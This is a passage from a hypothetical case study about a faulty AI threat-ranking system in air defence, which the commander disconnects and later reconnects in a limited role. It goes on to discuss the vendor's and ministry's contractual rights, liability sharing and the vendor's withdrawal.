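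In hour 5, Lookout ranks a returning transport aircraft as the most urgent threat. An officer sees that it used an hour-old position, and the commander disconnects Lookout within a minute. The staff rank reports by hand, as they have practised.

*Hour 8.* The vendor's cleared engineers arrive and give the same reports to the stored copy of the original Waybill. That copy also confuses the time zones, so the fault was probably present at delivery.

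By hour 13, the ministry's engineers are converting every report to a single time zone before Lookout reads it. They record the change and test it on old radar tracks.

At hour 16, the staff are tired and falling behind. The vendor's engineers want a longer test, but the commander reconnects Lookout so that it can rank reports and leaves it disconnected from the warning software.

*Hour 26.* The arbiter rules that the ministry was entitled to use the exception, but must finish its tests within two weeks.

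*Hour 30.* The vendor announces that it will not supply another version for air defence, and the six-month transition begins.

In the earlier version of this case, the missile crew fired on the aircraft. In this version, the commander knew about a weakness in advance, and nobody had to ask who could stop the system. The contract gives the commander the decision at hour 16 but cannot ensure that it is right, and the two sides might still disagree about it. The engineers were right that the repair needed more testing, while the commander had good reason to fear that exhausted staff would miss an attack.

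The two sides could also disagree about who pays. If the crew had fired at hour 5, the vendor's fault and the ministry's choice of an untested use would both have contributed to the deaths. An indemnity based on who made the change does not divide the cost of an accident with two causes. The two sides could agree in advance to share that cost equally, so each would pay $5 million of a $10 million award.

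If the vendor objected to the war itself, better test results would not change its mind. Under the contract, the current version would keep running for six months, but the government could not force the vendor to supply the next one.

All of this also assumes that the ministry gave notice in the first place, since the vendor cannot see into an isolated network.
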